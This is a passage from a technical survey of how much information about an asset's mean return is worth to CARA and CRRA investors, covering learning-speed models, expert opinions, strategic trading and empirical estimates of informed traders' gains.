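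Extra information can also come from a direct signal about μ whose noise is independent of the price shocks, as in *Portfolio selection with costly information acquisition* (Liang, Wang and Xia, 2025). If this signal supplies precision at rate p per year, the clock runs at speed 1 + σ²p. Both kinds of information have the same value if they produce the same clock, because the investor cares about how much the estimate will move and how closely it moves with the price, and the clock determines both.

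In Liang and Ye's model, the investor can watch m but not trade it. If m is a market index, a real investor could also hedge part of the price risk with an index fund. Their formulas leave out the further gain from this hedging.

### How uncertainty about the mean changes the investment

Liang and Ye's CARA investor holds the following amount of money in the asset:

exp[−r(T − t)] · [(z − r)/(bσ²)] · τ/(τ + T − t).

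The CRRA investor holds the following share of wealth, where a now stands for (1 − g)/g:

[(z − r)/(gσ²)] · τ/[τ − a(T − t)].

Without the last fraction, each expression is the rule Robert Merton derived around 1970 for an investor who knows that the mean is z. The last fraction adjusts this rule for uncertainty about the mean. The adjustment reduces the position under CARA and under CRRA with g above 1, and increases it under CRRA with g below 1. There is no adjustment for log utility, where g = 1 and a = 0.

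The CARA investor is cautious because an error in the estimated mean repeats every year. Over T years, the return has variance σ²T from price shocks and σ₀²T² from uncertainty about the mean. With a volatility of 20 per cent, σ₀ of 10 percentage points and T of two years, the variance per year is 0.06, compared with 0.04 from price shocks alone. The investor's initial position is therefore two thirds of what it would be with a known mean.

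The effect of g depends on when an extra dollar is most useful. The investor raises the estimate z when the price rises, so the asset makes money just as its prospects improve and loses money just as they worsen. Better prospects make an extra dollar now more useful because it will grow faster, but less useful because the investor expects to be richer at the end, when more money adds less utility. If g is above 1, the second effect is larger, so a dollar is most useful when prospects are poor. The investor therefore holds less of the asset, because it loses money at those times. If g is below 1, the first effect is larger and the investor holds more.

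Suppose the estimate exceeds the interest rate by 4 points, volatility is 20 per cent, t₀ is 4 and two years remain. The log investor puts 100 per cent of wealth into the asset, the same as if the mean were known. Uncertainty about the mean reduces the share from 50 to 40 per cent at g = 2 and from 20 to 14 per cent at g = 5. At g = 0.5 it raises the share from 200 to 400 per cent, most of which is borrowed.

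As the clock advances and the final date approaches, every investor moves towards the known-mean rule. Only information already gathered affects the position, so two investors with the same estimate, clock reading and utility function hold the same amount today, even if one will learn much faster from now on.

### What a faster clock is worth

Liang and Ye measure the value of extra information by the equivalent wealth gain, which under CARA equals the buying price. Their CARA formula is

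(1/2b) ∫₀ᵀ (T − t)τ′/[τ(τ + T − t)] dt,

minus the same expression for an investor who watches only prices. Here τ′ is the speed of the clock. Integrating by parts removes the speed and makes the formula much easier to read. The integrand is equal to

τ′/τ − τ′/(τ + T − t).

The first term integrates to ln[τ(T)/t₀]. For the second, the derivative of ln(τ + T − t) is (τ′ − 1)/(τ + T − t), so the integral of τ′/(τ + T − t) is

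ln[τ(T)/(t₀ + T)] + ∫₀ᵀ dt/(τ + T − t).

After subtraction τ(T) cancels, which leaves

(1/2b){ln(1 + T/t₀) − ∫₀ᵀ dt/(τ + T − t)}.

For an investor who watches only prices, τ + T − t is always t₀ + T. The value of the extra information is therefore

(1/2b) ∫₀ᵀ [1/(t₀ + T) − 1/(τ + T − t)] dt.

The CRRA formula simplifies in the same way. Its integrand is τ′/[τ − a(T − t)] − τ′/τ, and the derivative of ln[τ − a(T − t)] is (τ′ + a)/[τ − a(T − t)]. The logarithms again cancel, and the remaining integral has the coefficient a/[2(1 − g)], or 1/(2g). The result is

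ln(1 + gain/w) = (1/2g) ∫₀ᵀ {1/[t₀ + t − a(T − t)] − 1/[τ − a(T − t)]} dt.

For log utility, the right side is ½∫[1/(t₀ + t) − 1/τ]dt. Since 1/τ equals var(t)/σ², a log investor values information by how much it reduces the variance of the estimate, integrated over the period.

The table uses Liang and Ye's parameters, with t₀ = 4, T = 2 and initial wealth of $1,000. The last column is the value of learning the exact μ at the start.

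| Investor | Speed 2 | Speed 5 | Speed 10 | μ known at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, b = 0.001 | $22.8 | $60.8 | $89.7 | $166.7 |
| CRRA, g = 0.5 | $91.1 | $252.3 | $381.8 | $732.1 |
| CRRA, g = 1 | $29.9 | $80.5 | $119.8 | $224.7 |
| CRRA, g = 2 | $12.9 | $34.5 | $51.1 | $95.4 |
| CRRA, g = 5 | $4.8 | $12.8 | $18.9 | $35.1 |

More risk-averse investors gain less. Under CARA the value is exactly proportional to risk tolerance, 1/b, as it was for the one-off purchases in earlier sections. Under CRRA the gain is proportional to wealth, and here raising g from 1 to 2 cuts the gain by more than half.

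Returns to speed diminish because each additional year in τ reduces 1/(τ + T − t) by less than the one before. For the CARA investor, raising the speed from 1 to 2 is worth $22.8. Each further unit of speed is worth about $12.7 on average between 2 and 5, and about $5.8 between 5 and 10.

Early information is worth more than late information because the investor can use it for longer. Suppose extra information adds a total of 8 years to the clock. It is worth $60.8 to the CARA investor if it is spread evenly over the two years (speed 5), $78.0 if it all arrives at a steady rate in the first year, and $30.4 if it all arrives in the second year. The final estimate is equally precise in all three cases. Liang and Ye conclude that the best clock runs fastest at the start when the cost of speed is convex.

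#### Upper bounds on the value

If the investor learns μ at once, τ is infinite and the second term in each integral disappears. The value of extra information therefore cannot exceed

T/[2b(t₀ + T)]

under CARA. Under log utility, ln(1 + gain/w) cannot exceed ½ ln(1 + T/t₀), and for CRRA utility in general the limit is ½ ln[(t₀ + T)/(t₀ − aT)]. Perfect information was worth an infinite amount to the CARA investor who could bet on every state. Here the investor still faces the price shocks after learning the mean, so bets remain risky and the value stays finite.

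The CARA bound never exceeds 1/(2b), or $500 in the example, however long the horizon, because the investor eventually learns the mean from prices. The log investor's bound keeps rising with the horizon, from 22 per cent of wealth over two years to 145 per cent over twenty, because the investor reinvests the gains from knowing the mean.

#### The interest rate

Liang and Ye's claim that the interest rate does not matter is correct under CRRA, because interest multiplies wealth with and without the information by the same factor. Under CARA their formula gives an amount of wealth at the final date, which must be multiplied by exp(−rT) to give the information's value at the start. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, the $60.8 in the table becomes $57.2.

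### When expected utility becomes infinite

The CRRA results require the denominators above to stay positive. If g is below 1, this fails when t₀/T is at or below (1 − g)/g, which is the same as

g ≤ T/(t₀ + T).

Expected utility is then infinite, with or without extra information. With t₀ = 4 and T = 2, this happens when g is one third or less. At g = 0.5, it happens once the horizon reaches four years.

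Liang and Ye demonstrate the problem with a simple strategy that always keeps a share k of wealth in the asset. Apart from a fixed factor, the expected value of final wealth raised to the power 1 − g is

exp{(1 − g)k(μ₀ − r)T + ½(1 − g)²σ²k²T[T/t₀ − g/(1 − g)]}.

If the square bracket is positive, the investor can raise expected utility without limit by borrowing more. The term T/t₀ comes from uncertainty about the mean. A normal belief gives a tiny probability to enormous mean returns. Utility with g below 1 has no upper limit, so a heavily leveraged investor would become rich enough in those cases for them to dominate expected utility.

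Gabih, Kondakji and Wunderlich (2022), in *Well Posedness of Utility Maximization Problems Under Partial Information*, study the same problem when the mean return changes over time. They use Kim and Omberg's term "nirvana strategies" for strategies with infinite expected utility. Such a strategy always produces finite final wealth and may even be a poor one. Nirvana strategies cannot exist for g above 1, because utility never exceeds zero. The paper reports that they do not occur under log utility either.

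For g below 1, Gabih and colleagues give two conditions that together guarantee finite expected utility. The first applies even to an investor who can see the current mean, since the mean may later reach extreme values. The second applies only to investors who must estimate the mean, and requires the variance of the estimate to be small enough. In Liang and Ye's model the mean is constant, so expected utility can be infinite only for an investor who doesn't know the mean.

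Kim and Omberg regarded markets that allow nirvana as unrealistic, and values close to the threshold are similarly suspect. At g = 0.5 and t₀ = 4, learning μ at once is equivalent to a rise in wealth of 73 per cent for a two-year horizon, 165 per cent for three years and 789 per cent for 3.9 years. Such values reflect the extreme tail of the normal belief, about which nobody has evidence.

### Why learning can lose money

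The values so far are for information beyond what prices reveal. Pohlschmidt and Zhu (2026), in *Ex Ante and Scenario-Conditional Value of Information in Dynamic Portfolio Choice*, also value the information in prices themselves. They compare three CARA investors who start with the same belief. The first never updates it, the second learns from prices, and the third also receives an extra signal.

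In the example above, learning from prices is worth (1/2b)[ln(1 + T/t₀) − T/(t₀ + T)], or $36.1. Learning μ at once adds another $166.7, for a total of $202.7 after rounding. Over two years, an investor who learns only from prices therefore gains less than a fifth as much as a perfectly informed one.

These values are calculated in advance, averaging over all possible values of μ. Pohlschmidt and Zhu then hold each investor's strategy fixed and calculate its certainty equivalent for one value of μ at a time. Learning helps the investor correct a position that is too large or too small, but it also harms the investor, because random price movements lead them to revise the estimate and trade on noise. If the initial position is already right, learning only does harm.

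For an investor who learns from prices, the gain over never updating at a given μ is

(1/2b){T²G²/[σ²(t₀ + 2T)] − T/(t₀ + T) + ln[1 + T/(t₀ + T)]}.

G measures how wrong the initial position is. It is the asset's true mean return in excess of the interest rate, minus the excess return that would have justified that position. With the same parameters and G = 0, the price watcher is $22.8 worse off. If the initial estimate equals the interest rate, the investor who never updates holds none of the asset, and learning from prices does worse whenever the true mean is within about 6 percentage points of the interest rate. The investor assigns this a probability of 45 per cent. On average, the large gains when the mean is far from the initial estimate outweigh these losses.

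Over short horizons, the extra signal can leave the investor worse off. Pohlschmidt and Zhu prove that if the squared error of the initial estimate is less than half its variance, an investor who learns from prices does worse than one who never updates, and adding a signal of limited capacity increases the loss. A signal with enough capacity, however, does better than one with any fixed lower capacity, whatever the true mean. A fund manager who judges a research service by a single period's results could therefore easily cancel one that was worth buying.

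In the main case, capacity is a limit κ on how fast the signal can reduce entropy. The information clock then runs at speed 1 + 2κτ. It accelerates because the same fall in entropy requires a larger increase in precision as the estimate becomes more precise.

### Expert opinions on a changing mean

A constant mean return is hard to defend over long periods, so another group of models lets the mean fluctuate around a long-run level. These models also include "expert opinions", such as analysts' forecasts, company reports and ratings. Each opinion is an unbiased estimate of the current mean, with a normally distributed error of variance Γ.

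Gabih, Kondakji and colleagues (2014), in *Expert Opinions and Logarithmic Utility Maximization in a Market with Gaussian Drift*, solve the case of log utility. The mean μ follows

dμ = α(δ − μ)dt + β dB,

where δ is its long-run level, α is the speed at which it returns there and dB is a shock independent of the price shocks. Between opinions, the variance of the investor's estimate changes at the rate

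β² − 2α·var − var²/σ².

The first term is the uncertainty added as the mean moves. The second reflects the mean's tendency to return to its long-run level, and the third is learning from prices. When an opinion arrives, its precision 1/Γ adds to the investor's precision and the variance jumps down. The investor knows the dates of the opinions in advance and can calculate the whole path of the variance before any arrive.

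Each opinion moves the information clock forward by σ²/Γ years, but the clock can now also run backwards, because information goes out of date. The main example has a volatility of 25 per cent, α = 3 and β = 1, so half of any gap between the mean and its long-run level closes in about 12 weeks. Without any information, the standard deviation of the mean is 41 points. Watching prices can reduce this to 35 points but no further, and the clock then stops at half a year.

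An opinion with an error of 50 points provides as much information as a quarter of a year of observation. With ten such opinions a year, the standard deviation eventually follows a regular cycle, falling to about 27 points after each opinion and rising to about 32 before the next.

A log investor's expected utility depends on these variances only through their sum over time, as in Liang and Ye's model. Gabih and colleagues express the result as an efficiency, which is the wealth a fully informed investor would need to do as well as the given investor does with $1. If an investor with wealth w has efficiency E₀ with prices alone and E₁ with prices and opinions, the buying price of the opinions is w(1 − E₀/E₁).

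| Opinions in one year | Efficiency | Buying price (% of wealth) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | – |
| 10 | 47.1% | 24.4 |
| 100 | 70.4% | 49.4 |
| 1,000 | 88.4% | 59.7 |
| 10,000 | 96.1% | 62.9 |
| Full information | 100% | 64.4 |

The ten opinions are worth more than the price history. An investor who sees only the opinions has an efficiency of 43.5 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent for one who sees only prices. But these figures also reflect an extreme choice of parameters. In Liang and Ye's example, a log investor who watches only prices has an efficiency of 82 per cent, because the investor's initial estimate is fairly good and never goes out of date.

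#### Other levels of risk aversion

Gabih, Kondakji and Wunderlich (2023) extend the model to general CRRA utility in *Power Utility Maximization with Expert Opinions at Fixed Arrival Times*. They solve it backwards from the final date, one expert opinion at a time. Each opinion moves the investor closer to the rule for a known mean, as a faster clock does in Liang and Ye's model.

In the numerical experiments, the buying price rises with the number of opinions and levels off at the value of full information. Making each opinion more accurate also raises the price, but it levels off below that value. Even ten perfect opinions a year are worth less than full information, because the investor has to guess how the mean has moved between them. Less risk-averse investors lose more from being uninformed, as efficiency is lower at g = 0.7 than at g = 1.3. This agrees with Liang and Ye's finding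 that less risk-averse investors value extra information more.

If analysts publish more often and each opinion stays equally accurate, the investor eventually learns the mean exactly. If the error variance instead grows in proportion to the number of opinions, the investor's efficiency approaches a limit below 100 per cent, and around 50 opinions a year bring it close to that limit. The first case requires each opinion's error to be independent of the others. Gabih and colleagues acknowledge that groupthink among analysts makes independent errors hard to justify, although they are discussing opinions about different assets.

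The model also assumes that experts report their own accuracy correctly. In one example from the 2023 article, an analyst is 90 per cent confident that a share's average return is between 6 and 10 per cent, which implies an error with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. For a share with a volatility of 20 per cent, this opinion would advance the information clock by about 270 years. If the analyst was overconfident, an investor who believed the stated accuracy would pay far too much for the opinion.

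#### Opinions at unpredictable times

Unlike company reports, news doesn't arrive on known dates. Gabih and Wunderlich let opinions arrive at random, at a constant average rate. The investor then can't calculate the future variance of the estimate in advance, because it depends on when the next opinion arrives. The investor therefore has to track the variance as well as the estimate, and the problem no longer has a closed-form solution. Gabih and Wunderlich add a small artificial disturbance to the model to make the equations easier to handle. They prove that the utility of the resulting strategies approaches the best achievable utility as the disturbance shrinks.

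## Choosing how fast to learn

So far, the investor could not change the speed of the information clock. An investor who can hire more analysts or buy more data can choose the speed at each moment, and each extra unit of speed usually costs more than the last. In Liang and Ye's main example, running the clock at speed τ′ costs λ(τ′ − 1)² per year, which is zero for someone who only watches prices. At λ = 10, double speed costs $10 a year and triple speed costs $40.

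A convex cost makes it cheaper to spread the effort over time, but early information is worth more. For the CARA investor in the previous section's example (b = 0.001, t₀ = 4 and T = 2), adding 8 years to the clock was worth $78.0 when done in one year and $60.8 when spread over two. The faster plan costs 64λ and the slower one 32λ, so the faster plan is better only if λ is below about 0.54. The best plan starts fast and then slows down.

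### The best plan under CARA

Let x(t) = τ′(t) − 1 be the excess speed, and let D(t) = τ(t) + T − t. D starts at t₀ + T and grows at rate x. If the interest rate is zero, the value of the information minus its cost is

(1/2b) ∫₀ᵀ [1/(t₀ + T) − 1/D] dt − λ ∫₀ᵀ x² dt.

The calculus of variations finds the best path by requiring that no small change improves it. Replace D by D + εh, where ε is a small number and h is any smooth function that starts at zero. To first order, the net gain changes by ε times

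∫₀ᵀ h/(2bD²) dt − 2λ ∫₀ᵀ xh′ dt,

and integrating the second term by parts turns this into

∫₀ᵀ [1/(2bD²) + 2λx′]h dt − 2λx(T)h(T).

At the best plan, this expression is zero for every h. The square bracket must therefore be zero at all times, and x(T) must be zero too. Since x′ = τ″, the first requirement is

τ″ = −1/[4bλ(τ + T − t)²],

which is Liang and Ye's condition. They leave the starting speed to a numerical search, but the second requirement determines it. The speed must return to 1 at T, because information that arrives at the last moment comes too late to use. Only one plan meets both requirements, and it is the best one, because 1/D and x² are both convex.

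Integrating the condition from t to T gives

x(t) = (1/4bλ) ∫ₜᵀ ds/[τ(s) + T − s]².

If we multiply both sides by 2λ, the left side is the marginal cost of speed at time t, and the right side is the value of having one more unit on the clock from t onwards. This value shrinks as the end approaches and is smaller if the clock is already far ahead.

The same equation describes a ball thrown straight up from a planet whose gravity weakens with the square of the distance. D is the ball's distance from the planet's centre, and the ball must reach its highest point exactly at T. Conservation of energy then gives

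x(t)² = (1/2bλ)[1/D(t) − 1/D(T)],

which makes exact solutions easy to compute.

If the cost is high, the investor buys little and D stays close to t₀ + T. The excess speed is then approximately

x(t) ≈ (T − t)/[4bλ(t₀ + T)²],

a straight line that falls to zero at T. With λ = 100 it starts at 0.139, close to the exact figure of 0.135. The table gives exact results for three levels of cost, except in the third column.

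| λ | Excess speed at the start | High-cost approximation | Clock at T (years) | Value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.14 | 13.9 | 10.9 | $57.59 | $17.72 | $39.87 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 7.06 | $17.35 | $7.62 | $9.73 |
| 100 | 0.135 | 0.139 | 6.13 | $2.44 | $1.20 | $1.24 |

Without extra information, the clock would reach 6. At λ = 1, the best constant speed is about 3.8, which gives a net gain of about $33. The declining plan adds less to the clock in total, 4.9 years instead of 5.6, but its net gain is about a fifth larger because the information arrives sooner.

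The path depends on b and λ only through their product. An investor who is half as risk-averse therefore learns exactly as fast as one whose costs are half as high.

#### Horizon and volatility

In the high-cost approximation, initial effort is greatest when the horizon T equals t₀, the length of price history that would be as informative as the initial belief. This explains two results that Liang and colleagues found numerically for an investor who buys a private signal at a cost proportional to the square of its precision. With their parameters, t₀ is 2.5 years, and initial effort peaks at a horizon of about 2.5 years.

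They attribute the decline at longer horizons to the convex cost, which makes moderate effort over a long period better than a burst at the start. But the approximation has the same peak, even though its best effort at one date doesn't depend on the effort at another. In the approximation, the decline comes from the factor 1/(t₀ + T)². With a long horizon, uncertainty about the mean keeps the investor's early position small, so a little more precision is worth less.

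Liang and colleagues also find that the precision bought at the start rises with the asset's volatility up to about 12 per cent, then falls. At that volatility, t₀ equals the one-year horizon they assume. Prices already reveal the mean when volatility is very low, so the investor needs no private signal. When volatility is very high, the investor holds too little of the asset to gain much from one.

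### The best plan under CRRA

Under CRRA, the equivalent wealth gain is w(M − 1), where ln M is the integral that the previous section derived.

A small change in the plan raises the gain by wM times the change in ln M. Apart from that factor, the derivation is the same as before, and it gives

τ″ = −y/{4gλ[τ − a(T − t)]²}, with a = (1 − g)/g and y = wM.

Liang and Ye reach this equation by a different route and describe y only as a positive number, but wM is initial wealth plus the value of the information. Their proof also implies this, because they introduce y as an extra variable to maximise over, and setting the derivative to zero gives the same sum.

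The ratio y/g takes the place of 1/b in the CARA condition. It is the risk tolerance of a CRRA investor whose wealth is w plus the value of the information. If the cost is high, that value is small and the excess speed at the start is approximately

wT/{4λ(t₀ + T)[g(t₀ + T) − T]}.

For an investor with $1,000 and λ = 100, this is 0.208 at g = 1, 0.083 at g = 2 and 0.030 at g = 5, so less risk-averse investors learn faster. The formula goes to infinity as g falls to T/(t₀ + T), the level at which expected utility becomes infinite.

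Wealthier investors also learn faster. Dividing the net gain by w leaves (M − 1) minus (λ/w) times the integral of x², so someone with ten times the wealth behaves as if speed cost a tenth as much. At λ = 100, a log investor with $1,000 starts with an excess speed of 0.20, and one with $10,000 starts with 1.61. This effect underlies Arrow's argument about inequality, and as before, it disappears if the cost scales with wealth.

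### Why effort declines

Liang and Ye give a simple argument that effort never rises over time. Suppose the best plan ran the clock faster in some later month than in an earlier one. Reordering the speeds so that the fastest come first leaves the total cost unchanged, because each speed costs the same whenever the investor uses it. The clock ends at the same reading, but it is ahead of the original plan at some earlier times and never behind it. The value formulas rise with τ at every date, so the new plan is worth more, and the original plan was not the best.

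This argument holds even if the cost is not convex. Convexity affects only how gradually effort falls. Suppose the CARA investor pays a constant $10 for each year added to the clock. With no limit on speed, the investor does best to add 4 years at the start, which raises D from 6 to 10, and then stop.

Liang and colleagues solve the case of a constant price and a maximum learning speed. The investor learns as fast as possible until the remaining benefit of another unit, (T − t)/(2bD²), falls to the price, and then stops. If the maximum speed is 5 and the price is $10, the investor stops after about seven months. If the price is above $27.8, the investor doesn't buy any information.

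The argument does require the cost of a given speed to be the same at every date. Interest breaks this condition, because a dollar spent early would have grown by time T. With interest at rate r and a high cost, the CARA investor's excess speed is proportional to

(T − t)exp[−r(T − t)],

which rises until 1/r years before the end and then falls. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, effort rises at first only if the horizon is longer than 33 years.

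### Paying from the portfolio and reacting to news

Liang and Ye subtract the cost from a wealth figure and fix the plan in advance. A real investor pays the cost out of the portfolio over time and could react to news.

Under CARA, neither simplification changes the answer. Liang and colleagues deduct the cost from wealth as the investor incurs it, and they let effort depend on everything the investor has seen. They prove that the best plan is still non-random. The investor decides how fast to learn from the variance of the estimate alone, and then trades in proportion to the estimate. In the present notation, their investor minimises

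∫₀ᵀ [cost + 1/(2bD)] dt,

which is the same trade-off as above. News changes the investor's estimate and wealth, but under CARA neither affects the value of further information. The variance would affect it, but the investor can calculate the path of the variance in advance.

The proof covers smooth convex costs whose marginal cost starts at zero. Effort then stays above zero until the final date. If the first unit of speed has a positive marginal cost, the investor stops earlier, when the remaining benefit falls below that cost.

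Under CRRA, both simplifications matter. Suppose first that the plan is fixed and its total cost is C. If the interest rate is zero, the investor can set C aside at the start, so the certainty equivalent is proportional to (w − C)M, as for a one-off purchase. The condition for the best plan has the same form, but y is now w − C instead of w plus the value of the information. For the log investor with $1,000 and λ = 10, y falls from about 1,029 to about 988. Liang and Ye's version therefore overstates the best speed, though only slightly in this case.

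A fixed plan is also no longer best if the cost is in money. Richer CRRA investors learn faster, so an investor would want to speed up after portfolio gains and slow down after losses.

### When the decision-maker chooses when to stop

Declining effort also depends on a final date that the investor cannot change. Moscarini and Smith (2001), in *The Optimal Level of Experimentation*, study a decision-maker who can stop learning and act at any time. There are two possible states and two actions, such as building or abandoning a prototype. The decision-maker observes noisy evidence at intensity n, pays a convex cost c(n) per unit of time, and discounts the future at rate r. The decision-maker is risk-neutral or, equivalently, measures all payoffs and costs in utility.

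Let v be the value of the problem, meaning the expected discounted payoff from continuing in the best way, net of the remaining costs. The benefit of evidence is proportional to its intensity, so it equals nB for some B that depends on current beliefs. While learning continues, v satisfies

rv = max over n of [nB − c(n)].

The best intensity sets marginal cost equal to marginal benefit, so B = c′(n) and

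rv = nc′(n) − c(n).

The left side is the cost of delay, because waiting postpones a payoff worth v. The right side is the surplus from learning, which rises with n when the cost is convex. A higher v therefore goes with greater effort. If the cost is kn² for a constant k, then n = √(rv/k), so news that quadruples the value of a project doubles the effort put into it.

In the prototype example, research speeds up as success looks more likely. If each action is clearly good in one of the two states, effort can be lowest at intermediate beliefs and rise as the decision-maker gets closer to choosing either action. The option to learn is still worth most when the decision-maker is indifferent between the two actions, as in the fixed-stake problems, but effort depends on the total value v, which also includes the payoff from acting.

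In Liang and Ye's model, the investor uses each piece of information as soon as it arrives, and learning faster does not bring the final date closer. Moscarini and Smith's decision-maker receives no payoff until they act, so learning faster brings it forward. They therefore do best to delay the most expensive effort until they are close to a decision.

Spending on evidence rises over time on average for every cost of the form nᵏ with k greater than 1, although bad news can reduce it. This is because v is a convex function of beliefs, so its expected value increases as beliefs move. Moscarini and Smith prove an upward trend in the intensity itself only under a stricter condition, which these power costs do not meet. They note that drug trials pass through three phases of growing size, which is consistent with rising effort, but this is weak evidence because regulators require the phases.

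A higher discount rate lowers v but may raise rv, so it may increase effort. In the prototype example, it reduces effort when success looks unlikely and increases it when success looks likely. Without a fixed running cost, effort approaches zero as the discount rate does, because the decision-maker has no reason to hurry. As the cost becomes closer to linear, the decision-maker's behavior approaches running one massive experiment at the start.

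### When information goes out of date

If the mean return changes over time, an investor has to keep learning to stay informed. Knochenhauer, Merkel and Zhang (2024), in *Continuous-Time Dynamic Decision Making with Costly Information*, study an infinite-horizon problem in which a decision-maker tries to keep a quantity near zero while a hidden drift pushes it away. The drift fluctuates around a long-run level, and the decision-maker can run tests on it at a convex cost.

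The best rate of testing depends only on the variance of the estimate and rises with it. The rate and the variance both settle at steady levels, whatever the starting point. Someone who is very uncertain at first therefore tests intensively and then eases off, as in Liang and Ye's model, but does not stop if the steady rate of testing is positive. Someone who starts out well informed gradually tests more, because their knowledge goes out of date faster than they replace it.

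This gradual adjustment disappears when the cost is linear. Davies (2026), in *Persistence, patience and costly information acquisition*, studies an agent who forecasts a changing number each period. The agent loses the squared error of the forecast and pays a constant price for each unit of precision. The best policy is to reduce the variance to a target in a single purchase and then buy just enough precision each period to keep it there.

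Suppose the number carries over 90 per cent of its value from one period to the next and receives a shock of variance 1. A unit of precision costs 4, and the agent discounts the next period by 10 per cent. The agent's target variance is then 1.61, compared with 2 for an agent who cares only about the current period. Without any information the variance would be 5.26, so the patient agent first buys 0.43 units of precision and then 0.19 in every later period.

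More persistence has two opposite effects on the target variance. It keeps information useful for longer, which makes it worth buying more, but it also makes past shocks last longer, which adds uncertainty. In this example the target variance is lowest when about 79 per cent of the number carries over. The agent's total cost per period always rises with persistence.

A fixed charge for each purchase of information makes learning intermittent. In *When and what to learn in a changing world* (Barilla, 2025), a decision-maker chooses when to buy information and what to learn while the world switches between two states. The rest of the cost is posterior-separable, which gives no reason to spread learning out. Barilla proves that the decision-maker eventually either stops learning for good or updates at regular intervals.

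Whether a decision-maker keeps learning can depend on how much information they start with. One who starts with little may never find the first purchase worthwhile, while an otherwise identical one who starts with more keeps learning forever. In an application to portfolios, the less informed investor holds only the safe asset, and the better informed one earns higher returns from risky assets. Starting with little information no longer prevents learning when the fixed charge for information is negligible.

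### Traders who move the price

All these models leave out the effect of the investor's own trades on the price. *Strategic trading and unobservable information acquisition* (Banerjee and Breon-Drish, 2020) includes this effect in a model with a single large trader. The trader is risk-neutral and buys a flow of signals about an asset's payoff, which becomes public at a random date. Other people trade for reasons unrelated to the payoff. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and uses it to set the price, so heavy buying by the trader pushes the price up.

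If the cost of precision is convex, the best rate of learning satisfies

marginal cost of precision = (variance of the trader's estimate)²/(2 × price impact),

where price impact is the change in price per unit bought. For the CARA investor, risk aversion limits the size of the bets and hence the value of information. Here, price impact does the same for a trader who does not mind risk. With a quadratic cost, halving the price impact doubles the precision that the trader buys at that moment.

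Price impact falls when unrelated trading picks up, because the trader's orders are easier to hide. The volume of such trading varies unpredictably, so the trader cannot fix a plan in advance, and effort to learn can rise as well as fall. Learning faster does not make the price more informative at that moment, because the trader uses the information gradually and the market maker learns from the orders at the same rate however fast the trader is learning.

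Banerjee and Breon-Drish show that if the trader instead pays a fixed cost for one large piece of information, at a date the trader chooses and nobody else observes, no equilibrium exists in which the trader buys it. If the market maker expected the purchase at some later date, the trader could buy earlier and profit from prices that did not yet allow for an informed trader. If the market maker expected it at the start, the trader could gain by waiting a little, because waiting postpones the fee and an informed trader in the model is indifferent between trading now and trading slightly later.

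*Dynamics of Research and Strategic Trading*, also by Banerjee and Breon-Drish, presents a related model in which research may fail, so an outsider who sees a trader doing research cannot conclude that the trader is better informed. In this model, more frequent public disclosures can also lead the trader to do more private research instead of less.

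## What markets and experiments show

Researchers mostly infer the value of information from asset prices, because buyers rarely reveal what a source was worth to them. Some add up what informed traders gain at other people's expense, which requires no utility function. Others assume CRRA or similar utility and calculate what an investor should have been willing to pay for the information.

### What informed traders gain in total

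Kadan and Manela (2026) take the first approach in *The Value of Information*. They divide the market into informed traders, market makers and "noise traders", who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. One group's trading gains are another's losses, so if competition leaves market makers with no profit on average, informed traders gain what noise traders lose.

Noise traders lose because their own orders move the price against them. If an order for 1,000 shares raises the price by 1 cent, the buyer pays $10 more than the shares cost a moment earlier. The total loss is the sum of every noise trader's order multiplied by the accompanying price change, but it is hard to calculate because nobody can tell which orders come from noise traders.

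Kadan and Manela get round this by using a property of the standard models. An informed trader who wants to avoid moving the price spreads orders out smoothly, so that over a short time dt they are proportional to dt. Noise traders' orders and price changes are much more jagged, and both are of order √dt. The product of price changes and informed orders is then negligible over short intervals, which leaves

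informed traders' gain = E[Σ (price change × net orders)],

where net orders are all purchases minus all sales, whoever places them. Researchers can observe both terms on the right.

In Albert Kyle's 1985 model, the best known of these, the gain equals the standard deviation of the asset's value times the standard deviation of noise traders' net orders. If those standard deviations are $1 per share and 13,700 shares over a day, perfect information about the value is worth $13,700.

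That is also Kadan and Manela's average estimate for one US stock on one day. They use minute-by-minute data on 8,300 stocks from September 2003 to December 2024. Over a year, the average is about $3.5 million per stock and the median is about $1 million. The value more than triples on days when a company reports earnings. For all stocks together, the value is 0.04 per cent of market value a year.

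Investors spend far more than this on information. Over the same period, active management cost them 0.50 per cent of market value a year more than passively holding the whole market would have. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders stop buying information when its cost reaches its value to the next buyer, so they would never spend twelve times what all informed traders gain. Kadan and Manela call the gap a puzzle.

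### Two effects of risk aversion

Risk aversion makes the puzzle worse, because the 0.04 per cent is an expected gain and a risk-averse trader would pay less than that for uncertain profits. For a CARA investor who takes prices as given and receives a weak signal, the risk premium is half the expected gain. If that applied to all informed traders, the information would be worth only 0.02 per cent of market value.

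An extra dollar adds more utility when wealth is low, so average profit understates the value of information that pays off in a crisis. Informed traders' gains rose relative to market value in 2008 and 2020, when many people were losing money.

Kadan and Manela calculate an upper bound for this effect. The annual value has a standard deviation of about 0.03 per cent of market value. In the most extreme asset-pricing model they consider consistent with the data, the marginal value of wealth has a standard deviation of 1.48 times its mean. Even if the two were perfectly correlated, the adjustment would add 0.03 × 1.48, or about 0.04 percentage points, bringing the total to 0.08 per cent, less than a sixth of the fees.

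Most other changes to the assumptions lower the estimate. For example, if market makers earn a profit, informed traders receive only part of what noise traders lose. Extra services don't explain the fees either, because passive funds offer much the same diversification and convenience.

A more promising explanation is that some investors repeatedly buy shares that go on to do badly, so they lose more than the immediate price change on each trade. The measure leaves out those later losses. Kadan and Manela cite research on Taiwan in the late 1990s which found that individual investors' poor stock-picking cost them 0.6 per cent of market value a year. They know of no comparable total for the United States. Another possible explanation is that clients overpay for active management.

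### Price impact as a limit on value

In most of the earlier models, investors can trade any amount at a fixed price. If their orders move the price, as in Banerjee and Breon-Drish's model, the value of information is limited even for a risk-neutral investor.

The CARA-normal model can include price impact with one extra term. Suppose the asset starts at a fair price P, each unit bought raises the price by λ, and the investor pays the higher price on every unit. The certainty equivalent after the signal is then

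w + x(y − P) − λx² − ½bx²/(h₀ + h).

Choosing the best x and averaging over signals, exactly as before, gives

buying price = (1/2b) ln{1 + (h/h₀) · b/[b + 2λ(h₀ + h)]}.

When λ = 0, this is the earlier formula. As b approaches zero, the price approaches h/[4λh₀(h₀ + h)] instead of infinity. The table uses the earlier example, with h₀ = 1, h = 3 and money in thousands of dollars. In the last column, each unit bought raises the price by $1.

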